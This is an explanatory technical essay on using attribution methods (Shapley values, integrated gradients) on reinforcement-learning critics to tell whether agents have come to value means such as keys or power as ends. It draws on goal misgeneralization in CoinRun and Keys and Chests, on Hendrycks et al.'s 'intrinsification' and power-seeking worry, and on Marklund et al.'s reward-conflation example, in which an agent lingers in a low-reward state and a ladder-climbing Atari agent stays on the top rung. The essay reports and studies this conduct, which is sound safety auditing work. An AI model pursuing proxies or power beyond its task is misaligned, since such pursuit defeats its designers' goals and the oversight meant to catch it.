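# Using critic attribution to detect instrumental values that have become intrinsic

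## Critics, attribution and the difference between instrumental and intrinsic value

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The designers write a rule that assigns a number, the reward, when something they want happens, and a training procedure adjusts the program to collect more reward. Many of these programs contain a critic, a component that estimates from the current situation how much reward is still to come.

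Some AI safety researchers expect that trained programs will sometimes pursue things that were never rewarded themselves but helped to earn reward, such as money, keys or control over their surroundings, and will keep pursuing them where they no longer help. The critic is an obvious place to look for signs of this because it estimates how good each situation is, and attribution methods can break that estimate down by feature. It is less clear whether this breakdown can distinguish a means from an end, partly because of how critics learn.

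### States, rewards, actor and critic

The agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives the state, a description of its situation (in a video game, the picture on the screen), and picks an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is often zero. An episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single play of a game.

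Training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it arrives on the next step, 9 if it arrives one step later, and 8.1 one step after that, so delay reduces a reward's value even when the reward is certain.

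The value of a state is the average return the agent can expect from there, given how it behaves. Value therefore depends on both the state and the agent's behavior. For example, a square in a maze has a higher value for an agent that walks straight to the exit than for one that wanders about.

Actor-critic methods use two neural networks, or two branches of one. (A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts.) The actor, also called the policy, takes the state and gives a probability for each possible action. The critic takes the same state and gives $V(s)$, its estimate of the value. During training, when an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the procedure makes that action more likely in future. After training, the actor can usually run without the critic. An auditor who examines the critic is therefore examining something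 that shaped the agent's behaviour during training but, in most designs, plays no part in choosing its actions.

### How reward spreads back to earlier states

The critic learns its forecasts from experience, most simply through the temporal-difference update, which Sutton and Barto set out in their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*:

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,]$$

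The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error. It is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the state the agent just left. If the error is positive, the old estimate was too low and the rule raises it. The step size $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves.

In Sutton and Barto's example, a commuter leaves the office expecting to be home in 30 minutes. Five minutes later she reaches her car, sees rain, and expects the rest of the trip to take another 35. Her forecast for the whole trip is now 40 minutes, and the temporal-difference rule immediately revises the office estimate towards 40 (to 35, if $\alpha$ is one half). A method that learned only from actual outcomes would have to wait until she got home, 43 minutes after leaving the office. The temporal-difference update happens sooner, but it bases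 one estimate on another.

For example, in a chain of three states, the agent always goes from A to B to C. It receives a reward of 10 on leaving C, which ends the episode, and no reward at any other step. The value estimates for all three states start at zero, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

| Episodes completed | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
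| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| After very many | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

In the first episode, only C's estimate rises, because only C is next to the reward. B's estimate rises in the second episode because C's is now positive, and A's rises in the third. The reward of 10 never enters the update for A. The reward was zero every time the agent left A, so A's value of 8.1 came entirely from the estimate stored for B.

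It is impossible to tell from that final 8.1 which rewards produced it. A state that gave an immediate reward of 8.1 and nothing afterwards would have the same value as a state one step away from a reward of 9. Neuroscientists call such a number a cached value, meaning a summary of long-run reward that is no longer linked to the specific outcome behind it.

Suppose that leaving B now ends the episode with no reward. If training has stopped, the critic still gives 8.1 for A and 9 for B, and both are wrong. If training continues, the errors disappear, but with a lag. On the first run after this change, B falls to 4.5 while A stays at 8.1, because the rule compares A with B's stored value, which was still 9 when the agent left A. On the second run, A drops to about 6.1. After enough runs, both values approach zero.

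The chain keeps a separate table entry for every state. That is impossible for a game whose states are pictures, so a neural network computes the estimate from features of the picture, and similar pictures tend to get similar numbers. This can help, because a network whose training included broken chains may recognize a new one and output a low value straight away. But if the means and the reward always appeared together in training, the network had no data for learning to distinguish them, and its output for a picture with only one of them depends on which features it happened to use.

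### CoinRun and Keys and Chests

Two small video games from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) illustrate this. Both are adapted from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels, so an agent cannot do well by memorizing a handful of them.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else is rewarded. In the training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so heading for the coin, heading for the wall and heading right all get the same reward. In the test levels, the coin can be anywhere the agent can reach.

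Keys and Chests takes place in a maze. When the agent reaches a key, the key goes into an inventory shown in the top right corner of the screen. When an agent with at least one key reaches a chest, the chest opens, one key disappears from the inventory and the agent receives a reward. Collecting a key gives no reward. The training levels have twice as many chests as keys, so every key can open a chest. The test levels have twice as many keys as chests. In a test level with six keys and three chests, the agent needs only three keys, and a detour to collect another before opening the last chest lowers its discounted return by delaying the reward.

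### Instrumental value, intrinsic value and proxies

A key in the training levels clearly has instrumental value, because it leads to reward. The usual definitions concern goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines an instrumental goal as one that an agent does not directly value but pursues in order to achieve another. For example, a blogger who wants subscribers might try to write an insightful post. The AI Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value* contrasts instrumental values with terminal or intrinsic ones, which are ends in themselves. Its example is a student who studies only to qualify for a job, for whom good grades are a means to that end.

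These definitions fit an agent that makes plans, with ends at the top and means below, but they fit a critic badly because a critic outputs a single number for each state, with no separate entry for the reason. According to the wiki entry, the concept of a terminal value is not useful for every AI system. In a sense, everything a critic estimates beyond the next reward is also instrumental by design, since a value is only a forecast of reward.

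Intrinsic value needs a testable definition. Here it means value that a trained agent gives to a state, and acts on, even where that state cannot lead to reward. An agent would meet this definition if it collected surplus keys when no chest remained to open, and its critic assigned a higher value to having them. The definition is undemanding, since it includes an agent that merely acts on an outdated forecast. Anyone who wants "for its own sake" to mean more could also require, for instance, that the agent keep pursuing keys through long further training in which they never lead to reward.

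A proxy is a feature that was correlated with reward in training but may not be elsewhere. A proxy need not be a means to reward. A key helps to cause the reward, whereas the wall in CoinRun just happens to stand beside the coin. An agent could end up pursuing either one, but only the key would be a case of an instrumental value that had become intrinsic, because the wall never had any instrumental value.

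Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues a proxy in a new environment and earns little reward as a result. It can happen even when the designers specified the reward correctly, as they did in both games. Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition, which has to exclude agents that fail without pursuing any goal. They compare two explanations of a stretch of behaviour $\tau$. One is a mixture of goal-directed agents, each trying to optimize some reward function, and the other is a mixture of "devices", fixed rules for acting that optimize nothing. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the test environment while its behaviour there is, on average, more probable under the agent mixture: $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that it is generally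 hard to say in advance how likely each possible goal is.

### Why means might become ends

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Dan Hendrycks et al., 2023) contains the best-known statement of the worry. It calls the process "intrinsification" and begins with money. People learn to want money because it buys other things they want, and many then go on accumulating it with no purchase in mind. The paper cites experiments suggesting that receiving money can activate the brain's reward system much as pleasant tastes and smells do. It attributes this to association, since money so often accompanies satisfaction that it can eventually trigger the reward signal without any purchase. Reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever goes with reward, so an AI system might similarly start to seek conditions that used to coincide with success. The paper's most serious example is power. An agent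 that repeatedly found more power going with more reward might come to want power in general, beyond the particular forms of control its task requires.

They call this the most speculative part of their paper, and the parallel with money is weaker than it looks. In their account of the brain, money itself comes to trigger the reward signal. In an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, fixed code outside the network supplies the reward, so a key never starts to produce reward, however many chests it has opened. Instead, the critic's value estimate grows, as V(A) grew in the chain.

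Langosco and colleagues offer a more modest reason to expect trouble, one that doesn't rely on an analogy with the brain. Complicated environments contain many proxies for the real goal, and a proxy is often easier to learn, either because simpler features identify it or because the agent encounters it more often. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans care more about food and love than about their number of descendants.

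Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety and learning in the brain, points out that the rule that updates values is simple and has no foresight. It only moves one number towards another, so it cannot give an agent a taste for keys on the grounds that the taste will be useful in some long project later. The same simplicity works against intrinsification when learning continues, because the rule keeps correcting a forecast that keeps failing. Byrnes gives the example of a woman who has always enjoyed jazz, but puts some on while depressed and finds that it does nothing for her. She turns it off and learns not to bother putting it on in that mood.

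This is slightly at odds with Hendrycks and his co-authors, who link goal drift to agents that keep adapting after deployment. Further learning can create new values, but under the temporal-difference rule it also gradually removes old ones that no longer lead to reward, provided the agent encounters the cases where they fail. The agents most likely to keep a leftover value are therefore those whose weights no longer change and those that rarely encounter a key without a chest.

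### What an audit could claim

Attribution divides a network's output among its inputs or internal features, so an auditor can estimate how much of a critic's rating comes from the key on the screen and how much from the chest. The proposed audit would look for features that still contribute to a high rating in states where they cannot lead to reward, then check whether the agent acts to get them.

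For some feature or state X, such an auditor might end up making any of three claims:

1. The critic rates X highly.
2. The critic rates X highly even where X cannot pay.
3. The agent acts to get X where X cannot pay.

Any accurate critic should rate keys highly in ordinary conditions. Take an agent standing next to the last closed chest, which gives a reward of 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent holds a key, the reward arrives on the next step and the state is worth 1. If it has no key and needs ten extra steps to fetch one, the state is worth $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. A good critic should reflect this gap, and a good attribution should credit at least some of it to the key. So if an auditor finds that keys contribute heavily to the critic's output in the training levels, that is not evidence of a misplaced goal. The same is true of money, computing power or freedom of action in any environment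 where they help.

Once every chest is open, an extra key adds nothing to the return, so a critic that still raises its estimate for one is making an error. Training may have tied the value to the key itself, or a maze full of open chests may be so unlike the training pictures that the network's output there means very little. The agent also has to be able to perceive that the key is useless. If somebody had jammed the chests without changing their appearance, a high estimate would be a sensible forecast from the available information.

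Even a clear error of this kind shows only that the critic is wrong, and the agent may no longer use the critic. The actor learned from the critic's estimates, but it is a different function, and training can leave it with different behavior. It might walk past keys that the critic overvalues, or collect keys that the critic correctly values at zero. To show that the agent pursues keys when they cannot lead to reward, an auditor has to put it in a maze with spare keys and watch where it goes.

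## What theory says can be read from a value estimate

A hypothetical, simplified version of Keys and Chests is small enough to work through by hand. The agent holds $k$ keys, where $k$ is 0 or 1, and $c$ chests are still closed. If any chests are closed, one is a single step away, and opening it uses up the key and gives a reward of 1. There are no other keys, so the agent can then get no further reward. The correct value is therefore 1 when the agent has a key and at least one chest is closed, and 0 otherwise.

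Critic A computes $\min(k, c)$, the smaller of the two counts. Critic B computes $k$ and ignores the chests. Every state that either critic was trained on had at least one closed chest.

| State | Critic A | Critic B | Met in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key, one or more chests | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| One key, one or more chests | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| No key, no chests | 0 | 0 | No |
| One key, no chests | 0 | 1 | No |

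The two critics make the same forecast in every training state, so more training of the same kind cannot favour one over the other. They differ only in the last row, where the agent holds a key it cannot use. Critic A's forecast is correct there, while critic B's includes the kind of leftover value that an audit should find.

### Shapley values and the interaction term

One way to divide a critic's output between keys and chests comes from game theory, where the Shapley value shares out a team's earnings among its members. As Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) explain in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, the calculation amounts to adding the members one at a time in a random order, crediting each with the change on arrival, and averaging over all orders. For a network, the members are the $n$ input features:

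$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of features and $v(S)$ is the network's output when only the features in $S$ are present. A network cannot run with inputs missing, so "absent" needs a definition. The simplest choice is a baseline, a reference input that supplies the value of every absent feature.

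The method distinguishes critic A from critic B in the state with one key and two chests, written (1, 2), with (0, 0) as the baseline. Adding the key first leaves critic A's output at $\min(1, 0) = 0$, and adding the chests then raises it to 1. Adding the chests first also leaves the output at 0, and adding the key then raises it to 1. Averaged over the two orders, the key and the chests get 0.5 each. For critic B, the key raises the output by 1 in either order, so the key gets 1 and the chests get 0.

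An even split is ambiguous, though. A third critic that computed $k/2 + c/4$ would also output 1 in this state, and its Shapley values would also be 0.5 and 0.5. Yet it would rate a key without a chest at 0.5, and two chests without a key at 0.5 as well. What distinguishes critic A is that neither feature is worth anything without the other. The interaction term measures this directly, by comparing the joint effect with the two separate ones:

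$$I = v(\{k, c\}) - v(\{k\}) - v(\{c\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ for critic A, $1 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 0$ for critic B, and also 0 for the third critic. We would hope to see a positive interaction for a means, since a key should matter only through the chest. With two features, each Shapley value is that feature's effect on its own plus half the interaction, which is why the Shapley values alone can mislead.

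### Integrated gradients

Shapley values switch features on and off. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, instead move all the features together from the baseline to the input and add up the slopes along the way. The slope, or gradient, is how fast the output changes as one feature changes. The slope at the input itself is a poor guide because the output may have levelled off. In their example, a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, although the feature is responsible for the entire rise. Collecting slopes over the whole journey avoids this:

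$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the network, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline, and $\alpha$ the fraction of the straight line from $x'$ to $x$ already covered. The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The formula also works with the units of a hidden layer as the features, which is how researchers have applied it to CoinRun.

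Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 2), the agent notionally holds $\alpha$ keys and faces $2\alpha$ chests. There are always more chests than keys, so critic A outputs $\alpha$ the whole way. Its slope is 1 for keys and 0 for chests. Integrated gradients therefore attributes 1 to the key and 0 to the chests, as it does for critic B. An auditor using this method would report that both critics assign value to keys and neither depends on chests, which is wrong about critic A.

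Sundararajan and colleagues noticed this behaviour. They take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), and find that integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$, the scarcer input, while the Shapley calculation splits it evenly. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which is true for many purposes. Crediting only the scarce input is sensible when deciding which input to increase, but it is wrong for telling means from ends, because the auditor needs to know about the dependence on chests.

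With one key and one chest, the straight line runs along the crease where $k = c$, and $\min(k, c)$ has no well-defined slope there. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes this problem for path-based methods in networks that contain maximum functions or ReLUs, a common building block with a sharp bend. Software has to choose a slope at the crease by convention, and the attribution for critic A would depend on that choice.

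Theorems about which attribution method is uniquely correct don't help much here. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients treats interchangeable features alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that each such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Shapley values also have a uniqueness theorem, but Sundararajan and Najmi argue that it loses its meaning once there are several ways to define an absent feature, since these give very different results. None of the axioms concerns the difference between means and ends, so there is little reason to expect them to pick out the method that separates the two.

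### Which queries separate the critics

The choice of method matters less than whether the calculation ever evaluates the critic on a state with a key but no chest. The next table gives five explanations of the same state, (1, 2).

| Method and baseline | Consults (1, 0)? | Critic A: key, chests | Critic B: key, chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, from (0, 0) | Yes | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley, from (0, 1) | No | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
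| Integrated gradients, from (0, 0) | No | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, from (1, 0) | Yes | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley, averaged over training states | No | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Moving the baseline from no chests to one chest stops Shapley values from distinguishing the two critics, because all the states they combine are then training states, on which the critics agree. Integrated gradients become informative if the auditor uses the useless key as the baseline, because the chests then account for the entire rise in critic A and for nothing in critic B. Sundararajan and colleagues give the usual advice, which is to pick a baseline where the network's output is close to zero. Both critics output 0 at (0, 0) and at (0, 1), so this advice doesn't rule out the baseline that fails for Shapley values.

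To tell critics A and B apart, an attribution method must evaluate them outside the training distribution, but that alone is not sufficient. Integrated gradients depend on the straight line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 2). This line passes through half a key and one chest, a state that no agent has ever been in, but the critics agree there too. Baseline Shapley values depend only on the corners of the box between baseline and input, according to *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022). The critics disagree at only one of those corners, (1, 0), and the line does not pass near it.

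The last row of the table treats absent features differently, by averaging the critic's output over all training states that match the features known so far. Suppose every training episode starts with one key and two chests and stops one step after the agent opens a chest. The only training states are then (1, 2) and (0, 1), which occur equally often, and the critic's average output is 0.5. Knowing either that the agent has a key or that there are two chests is enough to identify the state as (1, 2). Whichever feature is revealed first therefore raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the second adds nothing, so each is credited with 0.25 when averaged over the two orders. The result is the same for both critics, although critic B never uses the chest count. The agent's own behaviour created the correlation between keys and chests, since opening a chest removes the key.

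This can seriously mislead an audit, because the credit given to chests looks reassuring. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) shows that averaging of this kind can give two correlated features similar credit when the model depends on only one of them. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same in a linear model of diabetes progression, where seven of the ten features received credit despite playing no part in the prediction.

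Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, state the general rule that Shapley values computed only from realistic data are identical for any two models that agree on that data. They regard this as an advantage. In one experiment, they trained a network to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained a second version to suppress its dependence on sex. The two made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data. Ordinary Shapley values, which combine features from different people, attributed none of the second network's predictions to sex. Shapley values computed from realistic data were similar for both networks, which Frye and colleagues think is right because both make nearly the same predictions for actual people.

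That argument is sound for a lender or an employer whose applicants resemble the training data, but it fails for goal misgeneralization, where the concern is what happens in situations that training lacked. An auditor may want to tell apart two critics that agree on all realistic data.

Frye and colleagues do raise an objection that applies here. A network is "untrained and potentially wildly misbehaved" away from its training data, so its output there may reflect nothing in particular. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, avoid spliced states for a related reason. They argue that nobody can interpret how the agent responds to a combination of features that corresponds to no valid state.

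However, a state can be missing from training and still be possible. An agent can be in a maze with a key and no closed chest, though it can't hold half a key. Taufiq and colleagues offer a version of Shapley values that evaluates the model only on inputs within a region the user chooses. They focus mostly on the region covered by the training data, but allow any other. An auditor could choose every state the game can produce, including those with surplus keys. The critic's estimates for states missing from training might still be noise, but they would apply to situations the agent could face.

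In this example, an auditor could skip attribution and look at the critic's output at (1, 0). Critics A and B differ only in that number, and every informative row of the table re-expresses that difference. Attribution is more useful when there are many features and nobody knows which ones to remove. But exact Shapley values for $d$ features need $d \times 2^{d-1}$ comparisons, which is 4 for two features and about 10.5 million for twenty. A picture has thousands of pixels, so practical methods sample combinations of features or take other shortcuts, which may skip the one combination that matters.

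### Value or error

Suppose an auditor finds that critic B assigns a value of 1 to a key that opens nothing. The critic might have acquired a value for keys, or it might be making a bad forecast, and its output is the same in either case.

As a forecast it is plainly wrong, and the temporal-difference error measures how wrong. If the agent keeps holding the useless key, it receives no reward and stays in the same state. With a discount rate of 0.9, the error on the first step is

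$$0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 1 = -0.1$$

If training continues with a separate table entry for this state and a learning rate of 0.1, each update changes the value by a tenth of the error, which multiplies the value by 0.99. The value halves in about 69 updates and falls to a hundredth of its starting level in about 459. The decay is slow because the target for each update is computed from the state's own value. If the episode ended after one step, the error would start at -1 and the value would halve in about 7 updates. If the episode didn't end and the discount rate were 0.99, halving would take about 693 updates.

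These figures matter to anyone who plans to test for intrinsic value by training further and checking whether the value persists. An ordinary stale forecast would also persist for fifty updates, so the tester would need to compare the result with the expected rate of decay. Persistence for many thousands of updates would be more surprising, but it still would not establish that the agent wants keys.

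Alternatively, the critic may be unable to represent the difference. Critic B amounts to $w \times k$, with a single adjustable weight $w$ that starts at 1. Every useless key lowers $w$ by an amount proportional to $0.1w$, and every key that opens a chest raises it in proportion to $1 - w$. If half of the updates come from each kind of state, $w$ settles at about 0.91, where these changes balance. More training will not help, because a critic that ignores chests cannot lower one estimate without lowering the other.

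The actor could keep collecting useless keys even after the critic has stopped valuing them. If a spare key lay beside the agent in a maze with no closed chests, picking it up would produce a temporal-difference error of $0 + 0.9 \times 1 - 0 = 0.9$ under critic B. This positive error would strengthen the habit of collecting useless keys until the critic's estimate fell to zero. Picking up a key would then produce no error, and with no reward left to delay, the actor would have no training signal to drop the habit. A test of persistence therefore needs to put the habit at a disadvantage, such as by placing a reward elsewhere that the agent reaches later if it stops for the key. If an agent kept making this detour through long training, and its critic could distinguish useful keys from useless ones, it would be hard to explain the behavior as the result of a critic that is slow to correct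 its forecasts.

A value that decays quickly under further training may still have been intrinsic. An agent that stops pursuing surplus keys after 500 updates still pursued them before that, and an agent deployed with fixed weights never gets those updates. Both agents meet the definition of intrinsic value used here, which is a sensible one for safety purposes.

Distinguishing error from value also requires knowing what the environment rewards, and we can't learn that from the critic alone. In a different game that pays 0.1 for every step spent holding a key, critic B's error in the last state would be $0.1 + 0.9 - 1 = 0$, and its estimate of 1 would be correct.

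### What a single estimate cannot reveal

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) wanted to explain an agent's choices by the outcome it expected. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, they prove that, in general, one cannot reconstruct this outcome after training from the value estimates alone.

The proof uses a small example with two routes. The agent starts at a fork where one action leads to an upper state and the other to a lower one, both without reward. From each of these states, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1, and there is no discounting. A well-trained agent can therefore get 2 by either route, so its value estimates for the fork and for both actions there are all 2. These estimates don't show which route the agent expects to follow. Likewise, if the upper route were a key and a chest and the lower one a coin, the estimate for the fork would not show which prize the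 agent expected to get.

The theorem requires an environment with more than one optimal policy. In the example, a lower route that yielded 1.9 would break the tie. An auditor could then recover the expected route by following the highest estimate from state to state, but would need several estimates and the layout. A single value of 2 would still be uninformative, as the 8.1 was in the chain of three states.

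The theorem also does not forbid comparing the critic's output across many states, which is what attribution does. Critics A and B give the same estimate at (1, 2) but different estimates at (1, 0), so one more query distinguishes them. Yau and colleagues show that an estimate does not contain a record of the expected future, but attribution only needs to find the features the estimate depends on. Extra queries cannot show why the estimate depends on those features. Critic B's estimate for the useless key might come from treating the key as good in itself, or from a learned association that amounts to expecting a chest to appear. Both would produce the same output in every state.

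A feature can also control what an agent does while contributing nothing to the value estimate, so an audit confined to value would miss it. Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that turns right at a junction because a road sign points right, although turning left would take it to its destination by a route of equal length. The sign gets credit for the turn but none for the expected return, which is 8 either way.

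Yau and colleagues propose keeping the missing record during training. Alongside each value, they store and update a belief map, which is a running count of the future states and actions behind that value, with distant ones discounted. Multiplying each entry in the map by its reward and adding the results gives back the value. For a table that starts from zero, this holds at every stage of training. In blackjack, the map for an agent trained on a small fixed set of past hands showed that the agent overestimated its risk of going bust, which explained why it stopped drawing cards too early.

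A belief map could help explain why a critic still values a key that has stopped being useful. If the map behind the key's value still included an opened chest, the critic would be relying on an outdated expectation. But the map attributes all value to expected rewards by construction, so it can't show whether the critic values the key in itself. The exact guarantee also fails for neural networks that start from random weights, though Yau and colleagues found that the method still worked well in their experiments. The method also has to be set up before training. Running a finished agent forward doesn't replace it, because that shows where the agent actually goes, which may differ from what its critic learned to expect.

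### Moving value into the reward

So far the reward has served as fixed ground, with anything the critic adds counting as means. In practice designers often pay an agent for progress as well as success, because an agent that receives a reward only at the very end learns slowly. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, how to do this without changing which behaviour is best. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and adds to the reward for each step

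$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the old state and $s'$ the new one. Let the potential be the number of keys. With $\gamma = 0.9$, picking up a key now pays 0.9 and each step of holding it costs 0.1. An agent that picks up a useless key and holds it forever gains 0.9 and later pays back a total that is also worth 0.9 after discounting. Collecting keys for their own sake earns nothing overall. Opening a chest pays the original 1 minus the potential of the key it uses up, which comes to 0.

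The agent's best behaviour has not changed, but the reward has moved from the chest to the key. The critic's correct value in every state is now the old value minus the potential. A key with a chest to open is therefore worth 0, and a useless key is worth -1. Shapley values for the state (1, 2), again from the baseline (0, 0), are -0.5 for the key and +0.5 for the chests. An auditor might conclude that this agent dislikes keys, even though it collects them exactly as before.

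Reward and value therefore depend partly on the designer's choice of potential. If the designer uses the correct value itself as the potential, the new correct value is zero everywhere, and a critic trained on these rewards has nothing for an auditor to attribute, even though the agent may be entirely competent. An attribution to the critic means little unless the auditor knows exactly which reward the critic was predicting, including any reward added through the potential. The interaction term is less sensitive to this choice. In the key example it is still 1, because a potential that depends on keys alone cancels out of it, but a potential that combined keys and chests would change it.

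### When the reward function pays for the means

Rewarding an agent for changes in value is harmless, but *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that rewarding it for value itself can be disastrous. In the key game, for example, if the agent received a reward of 0.11 for every step it held a key, holding the key forever would be worth $0.11 / (1 - 0.9) = 1.1$. Opening the chest is worth only 1, so the best policy would be never to open it.

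Their own example has three states, and the objective is the average reward per step. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step and reaches the instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal state, where it receives a large reward $M$ and then returns to the common state. Under the best policy, the agent always tries to move on.

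Suppose, for illustration, that $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The instrumental state has a negative reward but an excellent value, because the large payment is only one step away. A reward function conflates the two, in their definition, if it is equivalent to the mixture

$$\hat r = (1 - \beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value under the best policy and $\beta$, above 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. With $\beta = 0.05$ the numbers are as follows, with values measured relative to the common state.

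| State | True reward | Value | Reward with 5% conflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental | -1 | 97.06 | 3.90 |
| Terminal | 100 | 99.03 | 99.95 |

Under the conflated reward, staying in the instrumental state gives a reward of 3.90 per step. The full cycle averages about 1.02 per step, because the agent waits so long in the common state before it can collect reward again. An agent that maximizes the conflated reward therefore stays in the instrumental state, where its true average reward is -1, the worst possible. Conflation barely changes the terminal state's reward. In this setting, the best policy under the conflated reward switches from cycling to staying at a conflation of about 2%.

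Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the same thing happens once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. The degree needed depends heavily on the environment. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, the values they use for one of their diagrams, it is about 13%. They say the danger arises when states with high reward are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in states with high value and low reward.

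They also explain how such a reward function might arise. A common technique learns the reward from people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, assuming that people judge each stretch by the reward within it. But people also consider where each stretch leads. Someone who wants the agent to reach a treasure will prefer a step towards it to a step away, though neither step has earned any reward yet. If people add the value of the final state to the reward within each stretch, and the data compares single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward equals the value function up to a constant. With this complete conflation, any $M$ above about 1.01 leads to the worst outcome in their example with $\epsilon = 0.01$.

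There is less evidence from larger environments. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on a learned reward had to use a ladder to reach a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues interpret this as the same failure. Their interpretation fits well, but their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings.

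The agent on the ladder would also mislead a critic audit. Its critic could be perfectly accurate, because it predicts the learned reward, and that reward really is high at the top rung. The temporal-difference errors would average zero, and further training on the same reward would never remove the value. The tests in this section would make it look like a firmly held intrinsic value, although the fault lies in the reward function rather than in how the critic generalized. An auditor should therefore inspect the reward first. This is easy in a game like chess. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) notes that the full reward in chess can be written as 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, so protecting the queen matters only as a way to win. The reward in CoinRun is just as simple, so any value its critic gives to objects other than the coin must come from what the critic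 learned.

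## Attribution studies of the CoinRun critic

Two research teams have used attribution on CoinRun critics. The first found a feature that responded to coins and raised the critic's estimate. The second moved the coin and saw agents, including the one the first team had studied, run past it.

### How Hilton's team read the critic

In 2020 Jacob Hilton and four colleagues published *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of an agent they had trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion time steps. The agent has no memory and sees one 64×64-pixel picture at a time, with two small squares in the top left corner that show its speed. The picture goes through five convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns wherever they appear, and then through further layers that combine the results. The final layer has ten outputs, nine for the actor's choice of action and one for the critic, so the actor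 and the critic share every earlier layer.

If the reward counts as 1, the critic's output in CoinRun is the estimated probability that the agent will get the coin, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for every time step it takes. An output of 95% could mean a 95% chance of getting the coin immediately, or certain success about 50 steps from now.

Hilton's team attributed the critic's output to the third convolutional layer rather than the pixels, because that was where they found units that responded to recognizable objects. Each activation in the layer belongs to one position in the picture and one of 32 channels, where a channel is a pattern detector that the network applies at every position. Let $A(x)$ be the layer's activations for picture $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so the critic's estimate is $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The team used integrated gradients with a layer of zeros as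 the baseline. Each activation's attribution is its value times the average slope of $F$ with respect to that activation along the straight line from zero to $A(x)$, and the team approximated this average with ten points. The attributions add up to $V(x) - F(0)$.

No image in the game produces a layer of zeros, but the critic's output for such a layer was of the same order as its average estimate. Hilton's team could therefore read a positive attribution as "good news", meaning something that makes success look more likely, and a negative one as "bad news". Both terms describe changes in the critic's forecast, so if the coin has always been beside the end wall, the wall is good news even to an agent that cares only about coins.

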